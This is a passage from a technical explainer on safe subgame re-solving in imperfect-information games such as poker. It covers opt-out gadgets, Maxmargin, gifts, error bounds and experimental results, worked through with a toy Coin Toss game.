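In advance, she therefore prefers black if yellow pays nothing and red if yellow pays 1. Suppose she then learns that the ball isn't yellow and updates every distribution. The chance of black is now at least 4/9 and the chance of red at least 3/7, so she bets on black in both versions, which reverses her plan in the second. Like the selling prices in Coin Toss, the payoff for yellow affects which plan is right even though she can no longer receive it.

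To keep to her plan, she can update only the distributions with at most 40 red balls in the first version, and only those with at least 40 in the second. A belief in exactly 40 red balls would fit both plans, but it would leave her indifferent between black and red, much as equilibrium beliefs do in Coin Toss. Hanany and Klibanoff show that even this belief can fail if she has a third option that pays 19/36 for either black or red. She still prefers her original bets in advance, but with a 50–50 belief she would switch to the new option. They conclude that a dynamically consistent updating rule must depend on the available choices and the earlier plan, as well as on what she has learned.

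In two-player games like Coin Toss, the agent needs to know little about the other branches. Ponssard studied games in which the opponent sees something private and makes one move, and the agent replies. He wrote the agent's problem as a linear program that minimises Σ *p*ₖ*v*ₖ, where *p*ₖ is the probability of private state *k* and *v*ₖ is a limit on what the opponent can earn in that state. The limit must hold for every move the opponent could make.

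Once the best values of *v*ₖ are known, the program splits into a separate problem for each of the opponent's moves. The agent can then choose any reply that keeps the opponent within the limits. These are 0.50 for Heads and −0.50 for Tails in Coin Toss, and 5/3 for a high card and 0 for a low one in the poker game. But finding the best limits requires solving the whole game, which would make replanning unnecessary.

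## How does an opt-out payoff keep re-solving safe?

Finding Ponssard's best limits on the opponent's earnings requires solving the whole game, so Burch and colleagues instead used limits the agent already has, which are the amounts the opponent can earn against the blueprint with each hand it might bring into the subgame. If a new subgame strategy keeps the opponent within these limits for every hand, the agent is no more exploitable than before.

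These limits are rarely the best possible, but the agent can calculate them by finding the opponent's best response to the blueprint. It also knows that at least one subgame strategy, the blueprint's own, meets them all.

### The safety theorem

Let *c*(*I*) be the opponent's counterfactual best-response value at information set *I* when the agent follows the blueprint, and let *v*(*I*) be the corresponding value when the agent uses a new strategy in the subgame. The theorem is that if *v*(*I*) ≤ *c*(*I*) for every opponent information set at the root of the subgame, then playing the new strategy in the subgame and the blueprint elsewhere is no more exploitable than playing the blueprint throughout.

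This is easy to check in Coin Toss. The opponent's best average per game is

½ · max(0.50, *v*(Heads)) + ½ · max(−0.50, *v*(Tails)),

where the first number in each bracket is the selling price. If neither *v*(Heads) nor *v*(Tails) goes up, the total can't go up either.

In a longer game, the proof repeats this step at each of the opponent's earlier decisions. It is simplest to multiply each value by the probability that chance and the agent contribute to reaching the information set. Call the result *V*. At an information set *J* before the subgame, the opponent's best response earns

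*V*(*J*) = max over actions *a* of [ *R*(*J*, *a*) + Σ *V*(*J′*) ].

*R*(*J*, *a*) is what the opponent earns in games that end before it reaches another information set. The sum covers the information sets *J′* that can come next after *a*, including those at the root of the subgame. The agent has changed its strategy only inside the subgame, so *R*(*J*, *a*) and the list of next information sets stay the same. The induction then runs as follows:

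1. At the root of the subgame, no *V* has gone up, by assumption. At information sets from which play can't reach the subgame, *V* hasn't changed.
2. If *V*(*J′*) hasn't gone up at any of the information sets that can follow *J*, then nothing inside the brackets has gone up. The maximum, *V*(*J*), therefore hasn't gone up.
3. Repeating step 2 leads back to the start of the game, where *V* gives the opponent's best-response value for the whole game.

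The limits have to be counterfactual values because an ordinary best response only has to play well with the hands it brings into the subgame. It can play the other hands badly without reducing its payoff, and a limit calculated from that bad play could be too low for any strategy to meet.

The theorem covers only the agent's own strategy. *Safe Subgame Resolving in Multiplayer Games* (Li and Huang, 2026) gives an example in which the opponent can either stop and win 1 or enter a subgame where the agent chooses between winning 0 and winning 1. In the blueprint, the opponent enters and the agent takes 0, so each player could gain 1 by switching to a best response. Re-solving makes the agent take the 1. The agent is exactly as exploitable as before, because the opponent can still win 1 by stopping. But the opponent's blueprint strategy now loses 1, so the opponent could gain 2 by switching.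 The pair of strategies is therefore further from equilibrium, as measured by the most that either player could gain by switching.

The theorem is also limited to two-player zero-sum games. With three players, value can pass between the two opponents. Li and Huang tested the standard method on three-player versions of Kuhn and Leduc poker. It raised the largest gain available to any one player by more than a small tolerance in 29% of updates in Kuhn poker and 2% in Leduc.

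### Building the gadget game

To find a strategy that meets the limits, Burch and colleagues solve a modified version of the subgame, which researchers now call a gadget game:

1. List the histories *h* at the root of the subgame, and group them by what the opponent knows. In poker this gives one information set *I* for each hand the opponent might hold.
2. For each history, compute the same weight *w*(*h*) as in a counterfactual value, which counts only chance and the agent's blueprint.
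3. Open the gadget game with a chance move that picks *h* with probability *w*(*h*)/*k*, where *k* is the sum of all the *w*(*h*).
4. Give the opponent a new decision. It can opt out, which ends the game and pays it *c*(*I*), or it can enter the subgame at *h*. It knows *I* but not *h*, so it must make the same choice for every history in *I*.
5. Copy the rest of the subgame unchanged and solve the whole thing. Keep the agent's half of the solution and discard the opponent's half.

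The original version also multiplies every payoff by *k*, but this only changes the unit.

The opponent opts out with any hand that would earn less by entering, so with each hand it gets the larger of *c*(*I*) and *v*(*I*). Solving the gadget game therefore means choosing the subgame strategy that minimises

Σ *p*(*I*) · max(*c*(*I*), *v*(*I*)),

where *p*(*I*) is the probability that the opening chance move picks a history in *I*. With the blueprint, *v*(*I*) equals *c*(*I*) everywhere, so the total is Σ *p*(*I*)·*c*(*I*). No strategy can get below this, because each maximum is at least *c*(*I*). Every solution must therefore reach exactly this total, which it can only do if *v*(*I*) ≤ *c*(*I*) at every information set that the chance move can pick. This is the condition in the theorem.

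An unsafe solver will give up a lot against one hand if it gains enough against a likelier one. The opt-out removes the incentive for this trade. In the gadget game, the agent gains nothing by pushing a hand's value below *c*(*I*), since the opponent opts out with that hand, but letting another hand's value rise above its limit lowers the agent's payoff.

The opponent's half of the solution isn't useful during play because the opponent's choices to enter or opt out are hypothetical. The agent's own values in the gadget game are unreliable because they depend on how often the opponent makes the hypothetical choice to enter with each hand. *Monte Carlo Continual Resolving for Online Strategy Computation in Imperfect Information Games* (2018) proves that the gadget game preserves the opponent's counterfactual values but warns that it doesn't preserve the agent's.

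### Why the opening chance move ignores the opponent's past play

The opponent could have acted differently earlier in the game if it had known how the agent would play the subgame. The choice between entering the subgame and opting out stands in for those earlier actions. Kubíček and colleagues write that the extra decisions let the opponent choose its own reach probabilities adversarially. If the opponent enters only with strong hands, for example, the agent faces the same range as it would against an opponent who had folded its weak hands earlier. A solution has to hold up against every range the opponent could produce this way.

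If we included the opponent's blueprint probabilities in step 2, the values *v*(*I*) would not change, because a player who remembers its own actions has the same probability of playing to every history in *I*, and this factor cancels out. Only the weights *p*(*I*) would change, and the exact solutions would be the same as long as those weights stayed above zero.

But some weights would fall to zero. If the blueprint opponent never reaches the subgame with a certain hand, the chance move would never deal it, and the gadget game would put no limit on what the opponent could win with it. Ganzfried and Sandholm's program ignored every hand weaker than its own ten and eight for this reason. Re-solving would also be less reliable against hands that the blueprint opponent rarely brings to the subgame, because an approximate solver loses little in the gadget game by handling them badly.

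The weights should include the agent's own probabilities because the agent followed the blueprint up to this point. If it holds strong hands more often after a big raise, the opponent's values should reflect that.

### Coin Toss with opt-out payoffs

Against Brown and Sandholm's blueprint for Coin Toss, the opponent averages $0 from playing a Heads coin and $0.50 from playing a Tails coin, so these are the opt-out payoffs. The agent has made no earlier moves, so the gadget game starts with Heads or Tails at equal probability. In the unsafe version, the chance of Heads was 60%.

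Suppose for now that the agent never forfeits and guesses Heads with probability *q*. Entering with a Heads coin earns the opponent 1 − 2*q*, which is at most 0 if *q* is at least 1/2. Entering with a Tails coin earns it 2*q* − 1, which is at most 0.50 if *q* is at most 3/4. Any *q* from 1/2 to 3/4 therefore solves the gadget game. The unsafe answer, always guessing Heads, does not solve it, because the opponent would enter with every Tails coin and win $1.

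If the agent can also forfeit, the conditions become that it guesses Heads with probability at least 1/2 and Tails with probability at least 1/4. The blueprint meets both minimums exactly and forfeits the remaining 1/4 of the time. Brown and Sandholm point out that the blueprint is therefore a solution to its own gadget game, even though guessing either side is always better than forfeiting. A solver could return it unchanged. Kubíček and colleagues find the same in a version of Matching Pennies where the blueprint forfeits half the time.

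The opponent averages $0.25 in the gadget game under all these solutions, but its average in the full game depends on which one the agent uses. If the agent guesses Tails with probability *t*, a best-responding opponent sells its Heads coins, plays its Tails coins and averages 0.75 − *t* dollars.

| Agent's strategy after "play" | Solves the gadget game? | Opponent's average if it follows the blueprint | Opponent's average if it responds optimally |
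|---|---|---|---|
| Blueprint (Heads 1/2, Tails 1/4, forfeit 1/4) | Yes | +0.0625 | +0.50 |
| Heads 3/4, Tails 1/4 | Yes | −0.125 | +0.50 |
| Heads 1/2, Tails 1/2 | Yes | −0.0625 | +0.25 |
| Always Heads (unsafe re-solving) | No | −0.1875 | +0.75 |
| Heads 1/4, Tails 3/4 (optimum) | No | 0 | 0 |

Re-solving with an opt-out payoff guarantees only that the agent's new strategy will be no more exploitable than the blueprint. Exploitability may halve or stay the same, depending on which solution the solver finds.

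The gadget game even excludes the best strategy, which is to guess Heads a quarter of the time. That would raise the opponent's value for playing a Heads coin from 0 to $0.50, above the opt-out payoff. In the full game this would do no harm, because the opponent can get $0.50 for that coin by selling it. But the gadget game doesn't include the selling price, and only later methods made use of this slack.

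### What approximation costs

In a large game, the agent can only solve the gadget game approximately, and the values it has stored may be slightly wrong too. Burch and colleagues prove that re-solving then raises exploitability by at most

(|*I*| − 1)·*ε*_S + *ε*_R.

Here |*I*| is the number of opponent information sets at the root of the subgame. *ε*_S is the most the opponent could gain at any one of these sets by improving on its recorded strategy, and *ε*_R is the exploitability of the agent's new strategy within the gadget game. Both errors are on the same scale as *V*, which is already weighted by the probability of reaching each information set.

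The fuller proof in *Time and Space* (Burch, 2017) shows where the two terms come from. It takes the opt-out payoffs from the value of both players' recorded strategies, which can be up to *ε*_S below what a best response would earn. In the gadget game, the total of the opponent's best-response values across hands can exceed the old total by at most *ε*_R. But in the worst case, the values of all hands but one fall by *ε*_S, and the value of the remaining hand rises by the sum of those falls plus *ε*_R. An opponent who notices this brings only that hand into the subgame.

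The multiplier on *ε*_S is 1,080 in the final betting round of hold'em, where the opponent may hold any of 1,081 hands. But if the opt-out payoffs are exact best-response values, no hand can be worth less in the gadget game than it was before. No decrease in one hand's value can then offset an increase in another's, so the bound shrinks to *ε*_R.

### Storing a strategy as a few numbers

Brown and Sandholm note that Burch's team originally designed re-solving to save memory, not to improve on a blueprint. A large computer solves the game, keeps one number for each information set at the root of each subgame, and deletes the strategies inside the subgames. A smaller computer can then compute a replacement for any subgame's strategy when play reaches that subgame. If the deleted strategy was part of an equilibrium, any replacement that is no more exploitable is also part of one, so a guarantee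 of "no worse" is enough for this purpose.

The same idea makes it possible to solve a game that is too big to store. Burch and colleagues' algorithm, CFR-D (counterfactual regret minimisation with decomposition), keeps full strategies only for the opening part of the game. In each round of self-play, it solves the subgames one at a time, using the probabilities implied by the current opening strategies. It records the values at the root of each subgame, deletes the solution, and uses the values to improve the opening strategies. At the end it has an approximate equilibrium for the opening and a set of average values that can serve as opt-out payoffs during play. Burch calculates that CFR-D could solve limit hold'em in less than 16 GiB of memory, compared with 262 TB for the usual method, by splitting the game just before the fourth shared card into an opening and 142,155 subgames. But CFR-D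 is slower, because it has to solve every subgame again in each round. It needs on the order of 1/*ε*⁴ steps to bring its error below *ε*, while the usual method needs on the order of 1/*ε*² rounds, and in 2014 it was too slow for limit hold'em.

### The Leduc hold'em experiments

Burch and colleagues first tested whether they could delete part of a strategy and recover it. They used Leduc hold'em, a game with six cards and two betting rounds, and computed an equilibrium that was exploitable for less than 2.5 × 10⁻¹¹ chips per hand. They kept the first-round strategy and the opponent's values at the start of the second round, and deleted everything else. Then they rebuilt the second-round strategy with between 100 and 6.4 million iterations of self-play, which took from a millisecond to 25 seconds.

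With the opt-out payoffs, exploitability kept falling as the number of iterations *T* grew, roughly in proportion to 1/√*T*, as expected from theory. With unsafe re-solving, exploitability levelled off at about 0.080 chips per hand. The safe method was about 0.1% slower.

The loss of 0.080 chips must come from ties, as in rock-paper-scissors, because the blueprint was almost exactly an equilibrium and false beliefs therefore can't explain it. The test used Ganzfried and Sandholm's version of the unsafe method, which removes dominated strategies, but that precaution wasn't enough here either.

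The second experiment started from a poor blueprint. The team solved an abstraction in which a player holding a Jack can't tell whether the shared card is a Queen or a King, and a player holding a King can't tell whether it is a Jack or a Queen. Players still know how strong their hand is against a random one, but they know less about what the opponent is likely to hold. With a Queen on the table, the opponent is less likely to have one, which affects whether a bluff will work. The resulting strategy was exploitable for 0.382 chips per hand in the full game.

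| Strategy for the second round | Exploitability (chips per hand) | Average winnings against the blueprint (chips per hand) |
|---|---|---|
| Blueprint | 0.382 | 0 |
| Unsafe re-solving | 0.39 | 0.032 |
| Safe re-solving | 0.23 to 0.29 | 0.028 |

Safe re-solving reduced exploitability to 0.33 within 200 iterations. After 2,000, exploitability kept fluctuating between 0.23 and 0.29 because the gadget game has many solutions and doesn't favor the least exploitable one. With unsafe re-solving, exploitability ended close to where it started, but Burch and colleagues call this a coincidence and say that in other situations the result can be less exploitable than the blueprint or much more exploitable.

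Against an opponent playing the blueprint, unsafe re-solving won 0.004 chips per hand more than safe re-solving, because it correctly assumed that the opponent had followed the blueprint earlier in the hand. When Burch changed the opponent to a best response to the blueprint, which plays the first round differently, safe re-solving did better by about 0.2 chips per hand. These results come from a single blueprint in a very small game, so the differences may not be the same size in full poker.

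Burch later found that the choice of opt-out payoffs strongly affects exploitability. An opponent who best-responds to a poor blueprint earns far more than it could in equilibrium, so limits based on best-response values are loose. Burch instead tried the opponent's self-play values, which are what it earns when both players follow the blueprint. In the same Leduc test, this cut exploitability from 0.288 to 0.143 chips per hand.

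However, some of the new limits may be too low for any strategy to meet, so the strict guarantee no longer applies. Burch proves that if no opt-out payoff is above the corresponding best-response value, and the payoffs fall short of those values by a total of *ε*, re-solving can raise exploitability by at most *ε*. When the blueprint is close to equilibrium, the payoffs are close to the best-response values, so *ε* is small. A poor blueprint can make *ε* large, but it also leaves much more room to improve.

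## Can safe re-solving improve on the old strategy and not merely match it?

The opt-out gadget treats every strategy that stays within its limits as equally good. In Coin Toss, one of these is the blueprint itself, which needlessly forfeits a dollar a quarter of the time. In *Refining Subgames in Large Imperfect Information Games*, Moravcik, Schmid and colleagues (2016) objected that such a method may return the original strategy even when much stronger ones exist. They proposed maximizing the margin by which the new strategy beats the limits.

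### Maxmargin

The margin of a new subgame strategy at an opponent information set *I* is

*M*(*I*) = *c*(*I*) − *v*(*I*).

As before, *c*(*I*) is what the opponent can earn from *I* against the blueprint, and *v*(*I*) is what it can earn against the new strategy. A positive margin means the hand is now worth less to the opponent. The safety theorem requires only that no margin is negative.

There is one margin for each hand the opponent might hold, and a change that increases one often reduces another. Moravcik and colleagues judge a strategy by its smallest margin. Their method, Maxmargin, looks for the subgame strategy that achieves

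max min *M*(*I*),

where the minimum is over the opponent's information sets at the root of the subgame and the maximum is over the agent's strategies. The blueprint's own margins are all zero, so the best strategy's smallest margin can't be below zero. Maxmargin is therefore safe, and each of its solutions also solves the opt-out gadget.

In the thesis *Solving Endgames in Large Imperfect-Information Games such as Poker* (2016), Ha, one of Maxmargin's inventors, writes the opt-out and Maxmargin methods as linear programs with almost the same constraints. The opt-out program maximizes the constant 0, so any strategy that meets the constraints is a solution. The Maxmargin program maximizes a variable *m*, which represents the gap between the old and new values.

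Self-play algorithms can often handle larger subgames than linear programming can, but they need a game to play. Moravcik's team therefore built a gadget whose equilibria are exactly the Maxmargin solutions. It changes the opt-out gadget as follows:

1. It removes the opt-out. Instead, it subtracts *c*(*I*) from every payoff the opponent can receive after starting from *I*. Against the blueprint, the opponent's best play then earns exactly zero from every starting information set.
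2. It replaces the opening chance move with a move by the opponent, who picks the information set *I* to start from.
3. A chance move then picks a history *h* in *I*, with probability *w*(*h*) divided by the total weight of the histories in *I*. The rest of the subgame is unchanged.

The opponent earns *v*(*I*) − *c*(*I*), or −*M*(*I*), by starting from *I*. It therefore picks the hand with the smallest margin, so the agent does best by making the smallest margin as large as possible.

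Maxmargin also guarantees an improvement when the opponent's best response to the new strategy enters the subgame. If it enters through *I*, exploitability falls by at least the smallest margin multiplied by *w*(*I*), the probability that chance and the agent contribute to reaching *I*. Ha proves this by working backwards, much as in the safety theorem. The best response takes the action leading to *I* at each earlier decision, so the drop in value at *I* carries back to the start of the game, scaled by *w*(*I*). If the best response avoids the subgame, the guarantee doesn't apply, but whatever the opponent still wins must come from other parts of the game.

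In Coin Toss, suppose the agent guesses Heads with probability *q* and never forfeits. The opt-out payoffs are 0 for Heads and 0.50 for Tails, so the margins are

*M*(Heads) = 0 − (1 − 2*q*) = 2*q* − 1,

*M*(Tails) = 0.50 − (2*q* − 1) = 1.50 − 2*q*.

Raising *q* increases one margin and reduces the other, so the smaller margin is largest when the two are equal, at *q* = 5/8, where both are 1/4. The opponent now averages −$0.25 from playing a Heads coin and $0.25 from playing a Tails coin. Its best response is to sell Heads and play Tails, for an average of ½ × 0.50 + ½ × 0.25 = $0.375. Against the blueprint it could average $0.50, so exploitability has fallen by $0.125, which is the margin of 1/4 times the ½ probability of Tails.

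The margin on Heads doesn't help the agent, because the opponent sells its Heads coins for $0.50 whether playing one would earn $0 or −$0.25. To gain that margin, the agent has to guess Heads more than half the time, which makes Tails coins more valuable to the opponent.

Ha tested the methods on an improved version of Nyx, which came second in one of the no-limit events at the 2014 Annual Computer Poker Competition. He re-solved about 2,000 subgames at the start of the final betting round, without merging any hands, and recorded the smallest margin in each. These margins averaged −518.5 milli-big-blinds per hand (mbb/h) for unsafe re-solving, 8.8 for the opt-out method and 101.5 for Maxmargin.

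Maxmargin was bound to come first because the test measures the quantity it maximizes, so the other two results are more informative. The opt-out method barely improved the worst-defended hand, although it had plenty of room to. With unsafe re-solving, at least one hand in a typical subgame became worth half a big blind more to the opponent. Exploitability didn't necessarily rise by that much, because the hand may be rare, or the opponent may have to make a move that loses value to bring it into the subgame.

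### Gifts

In Coin Toss, an opponent with a Heads coin averages $0 by playing against the blueprint but would earn $0.50 by selling the coin. Brown and Sandholm call this difference a gift. The opt-out gadget leaves this slack unused, but the agent can use it to guess Tails more often and so win more from Tails coins.

In a longer game, the opponent may have made several decisions on the way to *I*. For each of these decisions *J*, let *a* be the action that led towards *I*. The gift is

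*g*(*J*, *a*) = *c*(*J*) − *c*(*J*, *a*),

where *c*(*J*) is what the opponent can earn from *J* against the blueprint, and *c*(*J*, *a*) is what it can earn if it starts with *a*. The reach margin adds up the gifts along the path:

*M*ᵣ(*I*) = *M*(*I*) + Σ *g*(*J*, *a*).

A gift is never negative, so the reach margin is at least as large as the ordinary margin. The only change to the gadget game is adding the gifts to *c*(*I*). Brown and Sandholm apply this to both existing methods and call the results Reach-Resolve (with an opt-out) and Reach-Maxmargin.

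In Coin Toss, assume for now that selling ends the game. The gift is 0.50 for Heads and 0 for Tails, because playing a Tails coin is already the opponent's best option against the blueprint. The limit for Heads rises from 0 to 0.50, while the limit for Tails stays at 0.50. The reach margins are

*M*ᵣ(Heads) = 0.50 − (1 − 2*q*) = 2*q* − 0.50,

*M*ᵣ(Tails) = 0.50 − (2*q* − 1) = 1.50 − 2*q*.

They are equal at *q* = 1/2. Playing either coin then averages $0, so the opponent's best response is to sell Heads and play Tails, which earns an average of ½ × 0.50 + ½ × 0 = $0.25.

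The range for the opt-out method in the table below comes from the earlier formula 0.75 − *t*, where *t* is the chance of guessing Tails and can be anywhere from 1/4 to 1/2.

| Method | Agent's guess after "play" | Opponent's best average ($ per game) |
|---|---|---|
| Blueprint | Heads 1/2, Tails 1/4, forfeit 1/4 | 0.50 |
| Unsafe re-solving | Always Heads | 0.75 |
| Opt-out payoff | Heads 1/2 to 3/4, Tails 1/4 to 1/2 | 0.25 to 0.50, depending on the solution |
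| Maxmargin | Heads 5/8, Tails 3/8 | 0.375 |
| Reach-Maxmargin | Heads 1/2, Tails 1/2 | 0.25 |
| Optimum | Heads 1/4, Tails 3/4 | 0 |

Brown and Sandholm derive the optimum correctly when they introduce the game, but a later passage swaps the two probabilities. An agent that followed that passage and guessed Heads 3/4 of the time would lose $0.50 a game.

Reach-Maxmargin misses the optimum because it raises the smallest margin even when doing so doesn't help. At the optimum, the reach margins are 0 for Heads and 1 for Tails. Reach-Maxmargin makes both 1/2, although only the Tails margin reduces what a best-responding opponent wins. Reach-Resolve allows any strategy that guesses each side at least a quarter of the time. That includes the optimum, but also guessing Heads 3/4 of the time, which is as exploitable as the blueprint.

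### Gifts that re-solving takes away

In the full version of Coin Toss, selling leads to another subgame, which the agent would also re-solve. Suppose this lowers the opponent's value for selling a Heads coin from $0.50 to $0.25. An agent that relies on the blueprint's values will still count a gift of $0.50, and may let the opponent earn $0.50 by playing the coin. This is safe, because the opponent earns no more from a Heads coin than it could against the blueprint, but the agent loses the improvement it made in the other subgame.

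Brown and Sandholm avoid this by using a lower bound on each gift. In their experiments, they compare the opponent's action only with alternatives that end the game at once, such as folding in poker, because re-solving can't change the payoffs of those alternatives. In the full Coin Toss this lower bound is zero, so Reach-Maxmargin gives the same answer as Maxmargin.

Their theorem covers an agent that re-solves several separate subgames, each without knowing the new strategies in the others. Suppose it uses Reach-Maxmargin with lower bounds on the gifts, and the opponent's best response to the combined strategy enters subgame *S* through *I*. Then

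exploitability with *S* re-solved ≤ exploitability without *S* re-solved − *w*(*I*) · *M*ᵣ(*I*),

where the agent uses its new strategies in all the other subgames in both cases. This has the same form as the Maxmargin guarantee, with a margin that is at least as large.

### Why a gift has to be divided

An agent that re-solves whichever subgame comes up plays the same strategy as one that re-solved all of them before the game. So if an early gift counts towards many later subgames, the agent must not use the full gift in each one.

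Brown and Sandholm illustrate this with another version of Coin Toss. After the opponent plays the coin, a public chance move leads to one of two identical guessing subgames, *S*₁ and *S*₂, with equal probability. The blueprint guesses Heads and Tails equally often in both, so the opponent earns $0 on average from playing either coin. Selling a Heads coin earns $0.50, so playing it instead gives up $0.50.

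Suppose the agent re-solves only *S*₁ and always guesses Tails there. With a Heads coin, the opponent now earns $1 in *S*₁ and 0 in *S*₂, an average of $0.50, which is no more than they would get by selling the coin. With a Tails coin, they earn −$1 in *S*₁ and 0 in *S*₂, an average of −$0.50. These are the best possible limits, and the opponent can no longer average more than zero in the whole game. The limit for Heads in *S*₁ can rise by $1, twice the gift, because the game reaches *S*₁ only half the time.

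By the same reasoning, the agent could also always guess Tails in *S*₂. If it does so in both subgames, the opponent earns $1 every time it plays a Heads coin, twice what it would get by selling the coin. In this game, the mistake only cancels the improvement, because the opponent's extra winnings on Heads coins equal the agent's savings on Tails coins. The opponent's best average is $0.25, the same as against the blueprint. But if a Tails coin sold for nothing instead of −$0.50, that average would double to $0.50.

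The agent stays safe if the increases in the subgames' limits, each multiplied by the probability of reaching that subgame, add up to no more than the gift. Here it could raise the limit for Heads by $1 in *S*₁ and leave it alone in *S*₂, or raise it by $0.50 in both. It has to decide how to divide the gift before it knows which subgame will come up. Otherwise it could favour whichever subgame it reached, and the total could exceed the gift. Brown and Sandholm allow the same increase in every subgame.

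Dividing a gift equally among subgames is wasteful when there are many of them. In one of the poker games tested, the agent re-solves after a chance move with 1,755 possible outcomes. Many of the resulting subgames gain nothing from their share of a gift, while others would benefit from a larger one. The safe version of Reach-Maxmargin was less exploitable than Maxmargin in all nine comparisons, but by less than 1% in six of them.

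Multiplying the gifts by the number of outcomes weakens the guarantee, but it reduced exploitability further in all nine cases. Too large a factor can make the strategy more exploitable. In one test the best factor was about 1,000, and a factor of 100,000 gave a more exploitable strategy than ignoring gifts.

### When Maxmargin does worse than an opt-out

In January 2026, Kubíček and colleagues showed that Maxmargin can do worse than the opt-out method, even when the values are exact and the agent can solve the subgame completely. For years, researchers had generally regarded Maxmargin as an improvement on that method.

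A simple example is Matching Pennies with a forfeit option. The opponent secretly picks Heads or Tails. The agent then either picks a side, scoring 1 for a match and 0 otherwise, or forfeits and scores −1. In equilibrium, both players pick each side half the time and the agent averages 0.5. The blueprint forfeits half the time and picks Heads the other half, so the agent averages 0 against Heads and −0.5 against Tails.

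The opt-out gadget requires only that the agent does at least this well against each side. Any strategy that never forfeits meets that requirement, since it averages at least 0 against either side. Maxmargin has only one solution. If the agent never forfeits and picks Heads with probability *q*, it averages *q* against Heads and 1 − *q* against Tails, improving on the old strategy by *q* and 1.5 − *q* respectively. The solution is *q* = 3/4, where the two improvements are equal.

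| Agent's strategy | Solves the opt-out gadget? | Solves the Maxmargin gadget? | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blueprint (forfeit 1/2, Heads 1/2) | Yes | No | 1 |
| Always Heads | Yes | No | 0.5 |
| Heads 3/4, Tails 1/4 | Yes | Yes | 0.25 |
| Heads 1/2, Tails 1/2 | Yes | No | 0 |

Maxmargin equalizes the agent's improvements over the blueprint against Heads and Tails, when it should equalize the agent's results, because the opponent's best response depends only on the agent's new strategy. The blueprint did worse against Tails, which left more room to improve there, so Maxmargin shifts the agent towards Heads. The opt-out gadget avoids this bias but doesn't favor the best solution.

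DeepStack's designers reported that the opt-out method did better than Maxmargin in their early experiments. Researchers usually attributed this to inaccurate estimates of the opponent's values, which can set limits that no strategy can meet. According to Kubíček and colleagues, Maxmargin's bias could produce the same result even with perfect estimates.

Maxmargin can also leave obvious mistakes uncorrected. In another of their examples, a chance move picks one of three states with equal probability. The agent can tell only whether it is in state 1, and the opponent can tell only whether it is in state 3. They then play Matching Pennies without a forfeit. In state 1 the agent scores an extra point, unless it picks Tails and the opponent picks Heads, in which case it scores nothing.

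The agent should pick Heads two thirds of the time in state 1 and half the time otherwise, which guarantees it an average of 7/9. The blueprint is correct in states 2 and 3 but always picks Tails in state 1, so it guarantees only 1/3. (The paper's text attaches the faulty probability to the wrong information set, but only this version fits its figures.)

In state 3, the blueprint already holds the opponent to the lowest possible value, so the margin there can't be above zero. The highest achievable minimum margin is therefore zero, whatever the agent does in state 1. This means that always picking Tails in state 1, which has an exploitability of 4/9, is still a Maxmargin solution, as is the equilibrium strategy, which has an exploitability of 0.

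Sometimes neither gadget yields a good strategy. In rock-paper-scissors where the opponent moves first, suppose the blueprint always plays rock. An opponent who picked scissors loses every time, so the limit on its value is −1, and the only strategy that meets this limit is always playing rock. The opponent could have won 1 with paper, so it gave up a gift of 1 by picking rock and 2 by picking scissors. Adding these gifts would raise every limit to 1, and Reach-Maxmargin would then return the even mixture. But Brown and Sandholm's lower bound on these gifts is zero, because picking paper doesn't end the game at once.

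### Breaking the ties

When the opponent opts out with a particular hand, the agent loses nothing in the gadget by playing badly against that hand, as long as the opponent still has no reason to enter. In the real game, the opponent may well arrive with that hand. Kubíček and colleagues therefore look for solutions that also play well against hands with which the opponent would opt out.

Many refinements of Nash equilibrium require sensible play in situations that should never arise. They typically assume that players make every possible mistake with some tiny probability, which can make the computation numerically unstable. Here it is enough to assume mistakes at the decisions that the gadget adds for the opponent, because the gadget differs from the subgame only there.

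The result is called a gadget game sequential equilibrium. A prior *p* gives a positive probability to each action *a* at these added decisions. The opponent must take each action with probability greater than *ε* · *p*(*a*), and the refined equilibrium is an equilibrium of the gadget obtained in the limit as *ε* shrinks to zero. In the Matching Pennies example, the opponent now always enters with some probability. Forfeiting is worse for the agent against either side, so the blueprint is no longer a solution.

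Kubíček and colleagues prove that this restriction excludes nothing useful, because for every equilibrium of the gadget there is a refined equilibrium that is at least as good for the agent against every hand the opponent might bring into the subgame.

Both standard ways of solving the gadget need only small changes. A linear program normally maximizes the agent's guaranteed value in the gadget. The new version adds to this objective *ε* times the sum of the values at the start of the subgame, weighted by the prior. When *ε* is small enough, the extra term only breaks ties. To check this, the algorithm sets *ε* to zero and tests whether the solution is still optimal. If it isn't, the algorithm reduces *ε* and solves the program again.

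In counterfactual regret minimisation, the opponent mixes a small share of the prior into its current strategy at the added decisions:

new strategy = (1 − *ε*) × current strategy + *ε* × prior.

The algorithm adjusts the opponent's regrets to match. Each iteration takes about as long as before, but the algorithm may need more of them.

Kubíček and colleagues suggest setting the prior to the blueprint's probabilities that the opponent reaches the subgame with each hand, with a minimum of 0.001. Unsafe re-solving relies on the same probabilities, but here they decide only between strategies that already meet the safety limits. The prior matters most in the opt-out gadget, because the opponent may opt out with every hand, and then nothing else guides the agent's choice. In the Maxmargin gadget, the opponent must choose hands to start the subgame with, and the prior does not affect the agent's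 play against those hands.

Coin Toss shows that this prior doesn't always pick the least exploitable solution. The blueprint opponent plays 3/4 of its Heads coins and 1/2 of its Tails coins, so the prior favours Heads, and the agent guesses Heads as often as the limits allow, which is 3/4 of the time. It no longer forfeits, and it does better against an opponent who follows the blueprint, but a best-responding opponent still wins $0.50 a game, as much as before. With a prior that favoured Tails, the agent would have guessed each side half the time and lost $0.25 a game to a best-responding opponent. The theorem guarantees only that a good refined equilibrium exists, so experiments are needed to find out whether the blueprint is a useful prior in practice.

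### The 2026 experiments

Kubíček and colleagues measured exploitability in three small games: Leduc hold'em, a version of Goofspiel and a version of Liar's dice. In Goofspiel, players secretly bid for a series of prizes, using each of their five cards once. In Liar's dice, each player secretly rolls a four-sided die, then they take turns making rising claims about all the dice until one of them challenges.

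For each game they made 45 blueprints, taking 25 from different stages of self-play to imitate the rough strategies that programs use in practice and generating 20 at random. They then re-solved every subgame at a fixed point in the game, with 5,000 iterations and *ε* = 0.001. They compared the opt-out and Maxmargin gadgets, running each with no prior, with a prior that treats all actions alike, and with the blueprint prior.

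Adding a prior never increased exploitability and often reduced it, in some cases by more than 50%. The benefit was larger for the opt-out gadget. Maxmargin often did better than the opt-out gadget without a prior, as earlier work had found, but the order reversed in Leduc hold'em when a prior was added. The methods took longer to converge with a prior, but stopping them early gave results no worse than the same method without one.

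The opt-out gadget with the blueprint prior did about as well as unsafe re-solving or better. Unsafe re-solving was strong when the blueprint was poor but got worse as the blueprint improved. The gadget with this prior keeps its safety guarantee whether the blueprint is good or poor.

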